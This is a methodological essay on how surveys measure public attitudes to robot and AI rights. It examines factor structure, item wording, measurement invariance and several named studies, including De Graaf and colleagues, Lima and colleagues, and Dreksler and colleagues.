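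A more useful test would compare *H* for pairs of rights from the same group with *H* for pairs from different groups. If a single attitude and differences in popularity explain everything, the two values should be about the same, roughly 0.6 on the earlier assumptions. If the two attitudes in the simplified model are real, *H* for pairs from different groups should be nearer 0.46.

A further test is whether the order of popularity is the same for everyone. A scale can fail this test even when it otherwise works. *A Mokken scale analysis of the Kessler-6 screening measure*, a study of psychological distress among 6,450 older people in China, found that all six items rose with the underlying trait, but the coefficient for a common order was only 0.09, below the usual minimum of 0.3. For robots' rights, a common order would mean that people who are hostile to rights and people who favour them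 agree on which rights are easiest to accept. Dreksler and colleagues found that upkeep was relatively unpopular for AI systems with experiences, which is a reason to doubt that any such order holds for every kind of machine.

### Agreement habits and shared phrasing

The effect of a habit of agreeing with survey statements on the number of factors depends on how the items are worded. Because De Graaf and colleagues worded every item in favour of the right, the habit could inflate the general attitude in their data, but it can't explain why the rights divide into two groups.

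Researchers can detect a habit of agreeing with items regardless of content by wording half of them against rights, for example "An owner should be free to switch a robot off for good", and reversing those ratings before the analysis. But mixed wording can itself create a false factor. Suppose one attitude makes 20 items correlate at 0.5 and the habit accounts for another 10 per cent of each item's variance. Items worded in the same direction would then correlate at 0.6 and items worded in opposite directions at 0.4, which gives a second eigenvalue of 1 + 9 × 0.6 − 10 × 0.4 = 2.4. Researchers need items worded in both directions for each kind of right to distinguish this factor from a division among rights.

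Similar wording or meaning can also make two items correlate more strongly than the underlying attitude would. De Graaf and colleagues split one article of the covenant on civil and political rights into two items, voting for public officials and being elected to political positions. These items have the two highest loadings on the sociopolitical factor (0.99 and 0.94) and almost identical negative loadings on the functional factor. Someone who has just rejected votes for robots is unlikely to consider separately whether robots should hold office.

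One such pair is not enough to produce the second factor. If all 20 items correlated at 0.53 except for one pair that correlated at 0.90, the second eigenvalue would be only 0.80. The pair could still shift the sociopolitical factor towards elections and away from life and freedom. Energy and updates both concern what keeps a machine running, so they could likewise shift the functional factor towards upkeep. Repeating the analysis with only one item from each pair would show how much the division between the factors depends on these pairs.

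## How the choice and wording of rights changes the result

Two near-identical items can pull a factor towards their subject, as the items on voting and holding office may have done. But a subject with too few items cannot form its own factor, even if people's attitude to it is distinct.

The number of factors an analysis finds depends partly on which rights are listed. The simplified model of De Graaf and colleagues' data gives a rough idea of how many items a second factor needs. With 14 sociopolitical and six functional rights, the second eigenvalue is 1.75. With five functional rights it would be 1.57, with four 1.38, with three 1.16 and with two 0.93. Random ratings from 439 people would give a second eigenvalue of about 1.3, so parallel analysis would miss the second factor if the list had only three functional rights, even though respondents held the same two attitudes.

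### Two lists of rights

The table groups rights by subject. It covers the 20 rights in De Graaf and colleagues' survey and the 19 in the Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale, which has a single factor for rights.

| Subject | De Graaf and colleagues | Robot Rights and Responsibilities Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Politics and citizenship | 2 | 3 |
| Work, pay and property | 4 | 4 |
| Views and association | 2 | 2 |
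| Courts | 1 | 2 |
| Family and copying | 1 | 3 |
| Programming, data and new abilities | 2 | 4 |
| Continued existence | 2 | 1 |
| Decisions, movement and happiness | 3 | 0 |
| Energy and maintenance | 2 | 0 |
| Protection from abuse | 1 | 0 |

The last two rows contain half of De Graaf and colleagues' functional factor, and the scale has no items on those subjects. The other half covers a fair trial, self-development and processing data, for which the scale has two items on courts and four on programming. If subject alone determined which factor an item belongs to, those six items should have formed a second factor with an eigenvalue of about 1.7, but they belong to the same factor as the items on voting and marriage.

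The wording of the items may be the reason. De Graaf and colleagues asked whether robots should have the right to develop new capabilities. The nearest item in the scale, as listed in the HRI Scale Database, is that robots should be able to decide whether to improve their own programming. Another item would give them control over their source code. An owner can let a robot learn new skills without giving up any authority over it, but granting either of these other rights would mean giving some up. Rights on the same subject can therefore fall on different sides of the division, depending on whether the robot receives something or decides something.

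Shortening the scale may also have removed a second factor. According to the HRI Scale Database, the scale's developers published all the initial items, their loadings and the procedure for removing items. The final list alone doesn't show whether the initial set included items on energy, repair or abuse. If it did, and those items loaded poorly with the other rights, the developers found something like De Graaf and colleagues' division and then removed it from the scale. If it didn't, the single factor is no evidence about those rights.

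De Graaf and colleagues' own list also has a gap, with only one item on physical integrity and two on continued existence. The analysis could therefore hardly have shown three factors, even if respondents had held three separate attitudes to life, integrity and freedom.

### Turning human rights into robots' rights

De Graaf and colleagues wanted to avoid biological categories, so they rewrote human and animal rights to suit what machines appear to need. They also kept each item short and concrete. These are the main changes:

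| Original right | Item about robots |
|---|---|
| Life | Shape and form their own biography |
| Not being killed (from a draft declaration on animal rights) | Not be terminated indefinitely |
| Freedom from torture | Not be abused, physically or in any other way |
| Food | Access energy to recharge themselves |
| Health | Receive updates and maintenance |
| Education | Develop new capabilities over time |
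| Freely chosen work | Select and block the services they provide |
| Trade unions | Collectively pursue and protect robot interests |
| Reproduction | Copy and duplicate themselves |

The item on biography follows the philosopher Carl Wellman, who holds that a person's life consists of projects that may succeed or fail and memories of what has happened to them. But respondents saw only the item, which doesn't mention death or destruction, and most probably took it as a right to choose how to live. Its loadings are almost the same as those of the right to make one's own decisions, so the item may have measured support for freedom, even though it was derived from the right to life.

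The researchers added the word "indefinitely" to the item on termination to exclude temporary shutdowns, in response to the objection that cutting a robot's power is not murder because its personality returns with the power. In everyday English, though, an indefinite suspension has no set end but may well end, so a respondent could take the item to be about long storage. The scale's closest item is about who decides when a robot gets turned off, which covers a nightly shutdown as well as a final one. Neither questionnaire includes a plain question about whether people may destroy a robot.

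Replacing "torture" with "abuse" also matters, because people talk about abusing a rental car, whereas torture requires a victim who suffers. De Graaf and colleagues suspect that some respondents took "abuse" to mean damage to property. They also concede that "abuse" does not cover cruel punishment.

De Graaf and colleagues' translated health item covers only a claim to treatment, but a human patient also has a claim to refuse it. Refusal may matter even more for a robot, because an update can change its memories or character. Respondents who think of updates as repairs are rating a different right from those who think of them as alterations to a mind.

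De Graaf and colleagues concede that respondents may have rated energy as something a robot needs to be useful, not as a right. The original right to food does not depend on usefulness, because people who cannot work still have it. A new item could separate energy from usefulness in the same way: "An owner who no longer needs a robot should still have to keep it charged." Respondents would accept this if they thought of energy as a right but reject it if they thought of it as fuel. If support fell sharply and answers to the new item correlated with those on termination, energy would have joined the functional factor only because of how the original item described it.

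The existing survey data could show whether context affects how people understand the right to energy. Respondents answered the blocks of questions in random order, so some reached the rights questions just after being asked to suppose that robots feel pain or have memories, and others did not. If the energy item loaded differently in these two groups, it would mean that context had an effect.

### The two United Nations covenants

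Fourteen of the 20 rights come from the two United Nations covenants on human rights, and both factors include rights from each covenant. De Graaf and colleagues explain that economic, social and cultural rights require a state to act and spend money, whereas a state respects civil and political rights mainly by not interfering. Respondents might have made the same distinction between providing something and leaving someone alone.

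Energy and updates, which someone has to supply, fall on the same functional factor as protection from abuse, which requires only restraint, so respondents did not separate these two kinds of rights. The functional factor includes three of the economic covenant's six rights and two of the civil covenant's eight. But if five of the fourteen rights were picked at random, three or more would come from the economic covenant about a third of the time, so this small difference is not evidence that respondents followed the covenants.

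### Whether support for human rights also divides

People may separate some rights from others even when the holders are human. If so, a division in attitudes to robots' rights could be due to the rights themselves and have little to do with robots.

Diaz-Veizades and colleagues (1995), in *The Measurement and Structure of Human-Rights Attitudes*, gave a questionnaire to 365 North American college students. An exploratory analysis produced four factors, which they named social security, civilian constraint, equality and privacy. They validated this structure on a second sample of 212 students and 42 adults. *Venezuelan Adults' Views on the Indivisibility of Human Rights* (Guédez and Mullet, 2014) reports that the questionnaire had 116 items based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and describes the four factors as relatively independent.

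Later work supports this. Researchers used to score another questionnaire, the Attitudes Toward Human Rights Inventory, as a single scale, but it turned out to have three factors: personal liberties, civilian constraint and social security. Guédez and Mullet note that the number and content of the factors vary between countries. The list of rights varies as well. In *Human rights, institutional attitudes and ideological sympathies among Brazilian University students*, 832 students judged 30 rights, and a principal components analysis gave five factors.

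Differences in popularity cannot explain all of this. The American students' average support was above 6 out of 7 for social security, equality and privacy, yet these formed three factors. Civilian constraint is a more doubtful case. Its average was only about 4, and one of its items, that people should sometimes be kept from expressing their opinion, is worded against a right. Lower popularity or reversed wording could therefore have helped to set the factor apart. Wording is unlikely to be the whole reason, however, because another item in the same factor, that detaining people for political reasons is wrong, is worded in favour of a right (Guédez and Mullet, 2018, *French and Venezuelan People's Conceptualization of Human Rights*).

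So attitudes to rights can divide even when no robots are involved, but they divide in a different place. When the holders are human, the right to an adequate standard of living belongs to the social security factor. De Graaf and colleagues had six items from the economic covenant, enough for a similar factor to appear, but those items split between the two factors. Either people think differently about such rights when a machine holds them, or the translation changed what the items mean.

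Rights that can be worded identically for humans and robots, such as wages, property, voting, a fair trial, free expression and protection from abuse, could help to decide between these explanations. If ratings of protection from abuse and a fair trial formed a separate group from ratings of voting and property for humans too, the division would probably come from the rights. However, most people rate human rights close to 7, which leaves little variation to analyse. Asking which rights should give way when they conflict with public safety or cost would spread the answers out.

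Western Kentucky University's *Global Human Rights* reports that Sam McFarland and Melissa Mathews surveyed more than 200 people and divided attitudes to human rights into endorsement, commitment and restriction. The division is between kinds of question rather than kinds of right. People can endorse a right in principle without being committed to it, and Guédez and Mullet note that concern for human rights consistently ranks below concern for employment or national security. Both lists of robots' rights measure endorsement, so a rating of 7 for fair wages for robots doesn't show whether the respondent would pay higher prices to fund those wages.

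People can also believe that rights depend on one another even if their support for them divides into factors. Guédez and Mullet gave 80 Venezuelans 36 short descriptions of fictitious countries, which differed in social protection, civil liberties, equality and respect for private life. Participants rated how far each country respected human rights on an 11-point scale. Full social protection added 1.98 points to the rating in countries with full civil liberties but only 1.16 in countries with none. In the 2018 study, the corresponding figures for 50 French participants were 1.55 and 1.00. If participants had treated the rights as independent, social protection would have added the same amount in both kinds of country. Guédez and Mullet conclude that people multiply the four rights together instead of adding them.

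This result doesn't contradict the four factors, because correlations between ratings don't show how much people value one right when another is missing. A version for robots could describe countries with every combination of protections against destruction, damage and confinement. Someone might think that protecting a robot from damage achieves little if its owner can still destroy it, and separate ratings of each right wouldn't reveal that belief.

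### Nine items on life, integrity and freedom

A survey can separate the content of a right from its phrasing by putting several rights into the same set of wordings. Psychologists call this a multitrait–multimethod design. The nine items below put each of three rights into three wordings. Respondents would first read that "destroy" means making the robot impossible to restart or restore from a copy, "damage" means harming it in a way that a repair can undo, and "confine" means stopping it from going where it chooses.

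| Wording | Life | Integrity | Freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | A robot should have the right not to be destroyed. | A robot should have the right not to be damaged on purpose. | A robot should have the right not to be confined. |
| Wrongness | It is wrong to destroy a robot, even if its owner agrees. | It is wrong to damage a robot on purpose, even if its owner agrees. | It is wrong to confine a robot, even if its owner agrees. |
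| Owner's permission | A robot's owner should be free to destroy it. | A robot's owner should be free to damage it on purpose. | A robot's owner should be free to confine it. |

The analyst reverses the ratings in the last row so that a high number always means support for the robot. As a result, a habit of agreeing with statements lowers the scores in that row.

Three rights, each worded three ways, give nine items and 36 pairs of items. Nine pairs share only a right, nine share only a wording, and 18 share neither. If the average correlations were 0.60, 0.50 and 0.40 respectively, sharing a right would add 0.20 to the correlation between two items, twice as much as sharing a wording. If sharing a right added almost nothing, people would have one attitude to all three rights.

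Counting factors would not reveal this, because with those correlations the first eigenvalue is 4.8 and the next two are 0.9 each, so parallel analysis would keep only one factor. The analyst should instead compare the average correlations, or fit a confirmatory model with separate factors for rights and wordings. The survey should also mix the nine items with other questions. People who notice three versions of one question may try to answer them consistently, which would make the rights look more distinct than they are.

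The 18 pairs that share neither right nor wording provide the best test of De Graaf and colleagues' pattern, which groups life with freedom and separates integrity from both. There are six pairs for each combination of life, freedom and integrity. If the pattern is real, the average correlation should be highest for life and freedom. Two of the three wordings also prevent respondents from supporting a robot's integrity only to protect its owner's property. If integrity correlates with life as strongly as freedom does under those wordings, the original division probably came from the word "abuse".

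## How the machine described and the people asked change the result

The nine items keep the robot the same and vary the right. An experiment can also do the reverse, by describing different machines to different people and checking which rights gain support. If one general attitude lies behind all the answers, a description can affect a right only by changing that attitude:

change in support for a right = how strongly the right depends on the attitude × change in the attitude

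Some rights may then change more than others, but always in the same ratio. Suppose that describing a robot as able to feel pain raises support for protection from abuse by 0.6 points and support for a vote by 0.3. Any other description that raises support for protection by 0.2 should then raise support for a vote by about 0.1. If people who read that a robot acts without supervision became more willing to give it a vote but no more willing to protect it, a single attitude could not explain both results. (Floor and ceiling effects make the ratio approximate.)

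### Experience and agency

Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) proposed the best-known account of which features should matter. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, they asked people to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a dog, God and a robot called Kismet, on 18 mental capacities. Two dimensions accounted for most of the differences between the characters. One was experience, which includes pain, fear and pleasure. The other was agency, which includes planning, memory and self-control. People credited Kismet with some agency but very little experience. They were more reluctant to harm characters they rated higher on experience, and more inclined to think that characters they rated higher on agency deserved punishment for doing wrong.

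For robots, this account predicts that signs of feeling will raise support for protection from harm. Gray and colleagues linked agency to punishment, not to political rights, so it would be an extension of their account to predict that signs of agency will raise support for letting robots vote and make their own decisions. That prediction would match the division de Graaf and colleagues found.

Their method also doesn't directly address how attitudes to rights are structured. They averaged the ratings of each character and correlated capacities across the 13 characters, so their two dimensions describe differences between characters, such as a dog and God, rather than between respondents. Two rights could be correlated across beings, because beings that get one usually get the other, even if people who favor one right are no more likely than others to favor the other.

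Researchers also disagree about the number of dimensions. Dreksler and colleagues cite studies that found only one and others that found more than two. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) found three, which they called body, heart and mind. They put pain under body and pride under heart, although the older two-dimensional account counts both as experience.

Dreksler and colleagues' results fit the two dimensions, experience and agency, only loosely. They asked how much each of eight capacities contributes to a being deserving moral consideration, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal). The US public's average ratings were 2.80 for emotions and 2.76 for pleasure or pain, but 2.87 for self-awareness, which the survey team classes with agency. AI researchers' average rating for perception and awareness, which the team classes with experience, was only 1.92, well below their 2.68 for free will.

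The survey supports the basic prediction about protection. Among the public, 22 per cent agreed that society should protect AI welfare for its own sake if the AI lacks subjective experience, and 43 per cent agreed if the AI has it. Among AI researchers, the figures were 12 and 46 per cent. The same people rated both kinds of AI, which may have encouraged them to draw a contrast. More importantly, the survey covered autonomy, political rights and computing rights only for AI with subjective experience, so it can't show whether experience raises support for those rights by the same ratio.

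### Eleven rights before and after a short lesson

*Collecting the Public Perception of AI and Robot Rights* (Lima, Kim and colleagues, 2020) came closer to the test this section began with, because it varied the machine and asked about several rights. The researchers recruited 1,270 Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Some participants read about "robots" and others about "AI programs", and some descriptions called the machine fully autonomous. Participants rated 11 rights, which the researchers scored from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They then read cards about legal personhood, the status of being able to hold legal rights and duties, and rated the same rights again.

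| Right | Average before the cards | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Against cruel treatment and punishment | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| Freedom of speech | −0.39 | 0.21 |
| Copyright | −0.39 | 0.14 |
| Privacy | −0.58 | 0.17 |
| Free choice of occupation | −0.74 | 0.20 |
| Payment for work | −0.80 | 0.29 |
| Nationality | −0.81 | 0.29 |
| Suing and being sued | −0.83 | 0.28 |
| Entering contracts | −0.86 | 0.29 |
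| Life | −0.96 | 0.30 |
| Holding assets | −0.98 | 0.32 |

Protection from cruelty was the only right that participants favoured on average. They rejected the right to hold assets and the right to life most strongly, so in this survey too, people seem to treat destroying a robot and mistreating it as different questions.

Whether the text mentioned AI or robots made no difference to overall support. Calling the machine fully autonomous raised support slightly, by 0.10 standard deviations before the cards and 0.17 after them. In the second round, the increase was statistically significant for life (0.16), copyright (0.15), suing (0.14) and freedom of speech (0.13). An equal effect on all 11 rights would probably produce much the same pattern, so this is weak evidence that autonomy affects only some of them. If the rights correlate at about 0.5, an increase of 0.17 in people's average over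 all rights corresponds to about 0.13 for a single right. With some 635 people in each group, an estimated effect has to reach about 0.11 to be significant, so a true effect of 0.13 on every right would be significant for some rights and narrowly miss significance for others.

Whether people read about AI or robots mattered for only one right, suing and being sued. Participants were more willing to grant it to AI programs than to robots, by 0.18 standard deviations in the first round and 0.12 in the second. The first difference is probably too large to be chance, even allowing for 11 comparisons. However, this item combines a right with a liability. People who want someone to answer for an AI program's mistakes could support it without wanting to give the program anything, and Dreksler and colleagues found far more support for accountability than for most rights.

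The cards produced the clearest difference between rights. They raised support for the right to life by 0.30 but for protection from cruelty by only 0.04, too little to distinguish from chance. Average support for protection from cruelty was 1.8 points below the top of the scale, so Lima and colleagues' suggestion that it had little room to rise is hard to accept. Information about legal personhood may instead affect an attitude to legal and political rights, including the right to life, but not a separate attitude to cruelty.

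Judging by the table, though, there may be a simpler explanation that doesn't require two attitudes. Learning that rivers and companies can be legal persons may just have made people less sure of their first answers. For nine of the ten rights that participants had rejected, the average moved between 27 and 37 per cent of the way towards neutral, and for the tenth, freedom of speech, it moved 54 per cent. Protection from cruelty was already close to neutral, so its average could move little further in that direction.

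The effect depended on what the cards contained. Examples of non-human legal persons, such as companies and a river in New Zealand, raised average support by 0.41 points, while examples of humans who had lacked rights, such as slaves, raised it by 0.13. The non-human examples raised support most for suing (0.60) and contracts (0.58), which the cards presented as rights that companies have. These increases may reflect changed beliefs about what the law allows rather than about what a machine is owed.

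Lima and colleagues also randomised the phrasing of each statement. Support for protecting robots from cruelty was at least 0.39 standard deviations lower when the statement said that robots should have a "right" against cruelty than when it avoided the word. Many people therefore seem to think that cruelty to robots is unacceptable without thinking that robots have a claim against it. But the word "right" raised support for copyright, and support for the right to life was lowest when the statement was "No one should be able to turn off or kill robots", which doesn't use the word. Researchers would need to check whether protection from cruelty is still distinct from the other rights when every item uses the word "right" before treating it as a separate attitude to rights.

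### What one outcome cannot show

The experiment in *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* varied far more features but measured one outcome. Its 1,163 participants repeatedly chose which of two artificial beings it would be more morally wrong to harm, a question adapted from Gray and colleagues. Each participant saw seven of the 11 features. Expressing emotions to a great extent, compared with not at all, raised a being's chance of being chosen by 22 percentage points. Recognising emotions and cooperating with humans each raised it by 18 points, and trying to avoid damage raised it by 12.

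Expressing emotions is the clearest sign of experience on the list, so its large effect on a question about harm supports Gray and colleagues' account. But acting on moral judgements, which belongs to agency, mattered about as much, and the difference between the two effects was not significant. The researchers suggest that people see AIs as threatening and give them moral consideration if they seem well disposed towards humans. If so, consideration is partly a reward for good behaviour. That is an odd basis for a right against harm, since humans don't lose that right by being uncooperative.

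None of this can show how many attitudes people hold, because the ratio test needs at least two outcomes. The forced choice also removes differences in participants' general level of concern from the data, because someone who thinks that harming any AI is terrible and someone who thinks it trivial both have to pick one being from each pair. A general factor consists of those differences. Participants could instead rate each being separately on two or more questions, such as how wrong it would be to damage it and whether it should have a vote. If expressing emotions mainly changed the first rating and autonomy mainly changed the second, that would be strong evidence for separate attitudes.

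Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Whether We Care, How We Reason*, found that two reactions to the same robot can depend on different things. They showed 201 people a video of someone mistreating a spider-like robot, a two-legged robot or a humanoid. People who saw the two-legged robot or the humanoid were about 1.1 points angrier than those who saw the spider, and more willing to have a social relationship with the robot. The type of robot had no significant effect on their willingness to be physically near it, which depended instead on whether they valued care and fairness much more than loyalty, authority and purity.

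These reactions to the robots don't measure attitudes to their rights, and the videos differed in more than the robots. In one, a person pulled the spider's legs off, while in the others people kicked and pushed the robots. The written answers are more relevant. Those who saw the spider mostly rejected legal protection and said that property law was enough. About 40 per cent of the more traditionally minded people who saw a walking robot supported some form of protection, but many of them objected to what the kicking revealed about the person doing it, much as Kant objected to cruelty to animals. A humanlike body may therefore increase support for protecting robots without increasing belief that they have rights.

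### Legal protection, personhood and access to courts

In *Protecting Sentient Artificial Intelligence*, Martínez and Winter (2021) kept the machine constant and compared it with other holders of rights. They told 1,061 US adults to assume that an AI exists that can feel pleasure and pain. Participants said how much the law should protect the AI's welfare, whether it could count as a person, and whether it should have standing (the ability to bring a lawsuit). They answered the same questions about eight other groups, from fellow citizens to companies.

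The average desired protection for sentient AI was 50 on a scale from 0 to 100, about twice the level that participants thought it already had. Thirty-three per cent endorsed personhood for sentient AI and 35 per cent endorsed standing, so the capacity to suffer is not enough to persuade most people to grant either status. Both figures were lower than for any other group.

Across the nine groups, protection and standing are only loosely related. Companies had the lowest desired protection, at 48, yet 67 per cent of participants thought they should be able to sue. Animals scored 73 for protection, but only 48 per cent endorsed standing for them. The correlation between the two, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.49, although nine groups are too few for a precise figure. People evidently consider what a right is for as well as how much its holder matters. As with Gray and colleagues'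 characters, however, this is a pattern across holders, so it does not show whether the people who want more protection for sentient AI would also let it sue.

The closest evidence on whether the result depends on who is asked concerns politics. Liberals wanted more protection for sentient AI than conservatives did and were more likely to endorse personhood, but the two groups did not differ significantly on standing. Martínez and Winter suggest that compassion has less influence on judgements about lawsuits. But finding a significant political difference on personhood and not on standing doesn't establish that the size of the difference depends on the right. If the two estimates were about equally precise, chance could easily produce the gap between them.

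Dreksler and colleagues' regressions, which estimate how people's characteristics relate to their support for each right, need the same caution. Among the US public, older people were less supportive of autonomy and computing rights. People further to the political right were less supportive of computing rights, legal protection and pet-like care. Frequent users of generative AI were more supportive of legal protection, respect and care. Support for computing rights therefore varies with age as support for autonomy does, and with politics as support for legal protection does. The researchers describe these analyses as exploratory and did not correct for the number of tests.

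### When the same item measures different things

Comparing AI researchers with the public in the same survey gives firmer evidence that support for different rights does not always rise and fall together. The averages below are on a scale from −2 to 2 and concern an AI system that the respondent is confident has subjective experience.

| Right or protection | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
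| Legal protection from harm | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Care like that given to pets | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| The same respect as people | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| Computing rights | −0.16 | 0.23 |
| Civil and political rights | −0.46 | −0.35 |
| Autonomy | −0.55 | −0.40 |

AI researchers score about 0.4 lower on computing rights but 0.25 higher on legal protection, whereas a less favourable general attitude alone would lower both scores. Only the first difference is significant by itself after correction for the number of tests. But the contrast between the two differences is more than three and a half times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), even if each person's two ratings are unrelated. It would remain significant after correction for having picked the most striking of the 15 possible pairs.

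One explanation is that protection and upkeep depend on separate attitudes. Another is that "computing rights" means something different to people who build AI systems. A member of the public may imagine keeping a robot charged, while a researcher may think of the cost of running a large model indefinitely, or take "updates" to mean replacing one model with another.

The second explanation would be a failure of measurement invariance. A scale is measurement invariant if its items relate to the factors in the same way in every group. Researchers usually test this by fitting a confirmatory model to all the groups at once and adding restrictions in three steps. They check first whether the same items belong to the same factors, then whether the loadings are equal, and then whether people with the same attitude give each item the same average rating regardless of group. If the fit becomes clearly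 worse at a step, the groups differ in that respect. Equal loadings are enough to compare how items relate to the attitude, but comparing average attitudes also requires the third condition.

Pooling groups without this check can create a factor. For two groups of equal size, the covariance between two items in the pooled data is:

average covariance within the groups + ¼ × (group difference on one item) × (group difference on the other)

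If 20 rights, ten political and ten protective, all correlate at 0.5 within each of two countries, one attitude is enough to explain the correlations in both. But people in one country might rate the protective rights half a standard deviation higher and the political rights half a standard deviation lower than people in the other, perhaps because a word like "abuse" has a slightly different meaning there. In the pooled data, rights of the same kind would then correlate at 0.53 and rights of different kinds at 0.41. The second eigenvalue would rise from 0.5 to 1.65, close to the 1.75 in de Graaf and colleagues' data, even though nobody in either country holds two attitudes.

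Pooling can also make two attitudes look more alike. In the invented survey where items correlate at 0.6 within groups and 0.3 between them, the two factors correlate at 0.5. If that survey combined two countries that each had this pattern, and people in one rated every right one standard deviation higher, the factors would correlate at 0.65 in the pooled data.

De Graaf and colleagues' second factor also appears when only the Americans are analysed, so pooling the samples did not create it. But pooling may have changed how closely the factors correlate, and it could hide a different structure in Europe or Asia. The 97 Europeans are too few to test invariance reliably with 20 items. Many respondents outside the United States were also reading a second language and could easily have missed the difference between switching a robot off and terminating it "indefinitely".

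Lima and colleagues repeated their survey with 164 Americans chosen to resemble the population in age, gender and region. The 11 rights had a similar order of popularity in both samples, with a rank correlation of 0.86 before the cards and 0.66 after them. The correlations between rights could still differ between the samples.

### Sorting people instead of rights

Latent class analysis looks for groups that nobody has defined in advance. Factor analysis groups items, whereas this method sorts people into a few unobserved classes, each with its own probability of accepting each right. It assumes that the answers are unrelated within a class, so that any correlation in the whole sample comes from mixing the classes. The probability of a particular set of answers is then:

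sum over classes of (share of people in the class × product of that class's probabilities for each answer)

The analyst fits models with two, three, four or more classes and usually chooses the one that best balances fit and simplicity. Each respondent gets a probability of belonging to each class. With seven-point ratings, a related method, latent profile analysis, describes each class by its average ratings instead of the probability of each answer.

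Classes can be compatible with a single dimension. Suppose half the population accepts each right with a probability of 0.8 and the other half with a probability of 0.2. Any two rights then correlate at 0.36, and a factor analysis finds one factor on which every right loads at 0.6. The same correlations would appear if people varied smoothly along one attitude. A smooth spread of opinion can also produce several classes, as with cluster analysis.

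The attitudes therefore form a single dimension only if the classes follow a cumulative order. That order would fail if a sizeable class supported giving robots a vote but not protecting them from abuse, or if one class accepted a right to life but not to freedom and another accepted the reverse.

Average responses to the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute has repeated since 2021, can't show whether attitudes form a single dimension. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that in 2023, 71 per cent of US adults agreed that sentient AIs deserve respect and 38 per cent supported legal rights for them. At least 33 per cent must therefore have endorsed respect but not legal rights, while anywhere from zero to 29 per cent could have endorsed legal rights but not respect. At zero, the two answers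 would follow a perfect cumulative order, and at 29 per cent they would be negatively correlated. Finding the actual share requires each person's answers to both questions.

### Surveys before and after chatbots

Most of the evidence on whether these attitudes form a single dimension is older than the machines people now talk to. De Graaf and colleagues collected their data in 2020 and 2021, and Pauketat and Anthis asked about AIs as they existed in 2021. Lima and colleagues and Martínez and Winter also published before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Dreksler and colleagues' survey is from 2024, and Yang and colleagues published in 2026, but neither study tested whether attitudes to different rights form one factor.

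Chatbots could change what some of the rights mean to people. A chatbot can't be physically attacked, so "abuse" may now suggest insults as well as damage. "Termination" is less clear for a chatbot than for a robot, because a company can retire a model and keep a copy of it. Someone who thinks of a chatbot may also see less difference between its upkeep and its continued existence, since both mean that a company keeps running it.

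Chatbots could also change the correlations between ratings of different rights without changing what anyone thinks a right requires. In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, 18 per cent of the public thought it more likely than not that AI systems already had subjective experience, and 24 per cent thought they never would. If belief in a machine's mind raises support for every right, wide disagreement about minds makes ratings of all the rights rise and fall together. If chatbots have widened that disagreement since 2021, de Graaf and colleagues' 20 items would probably show a stronger general factor today.
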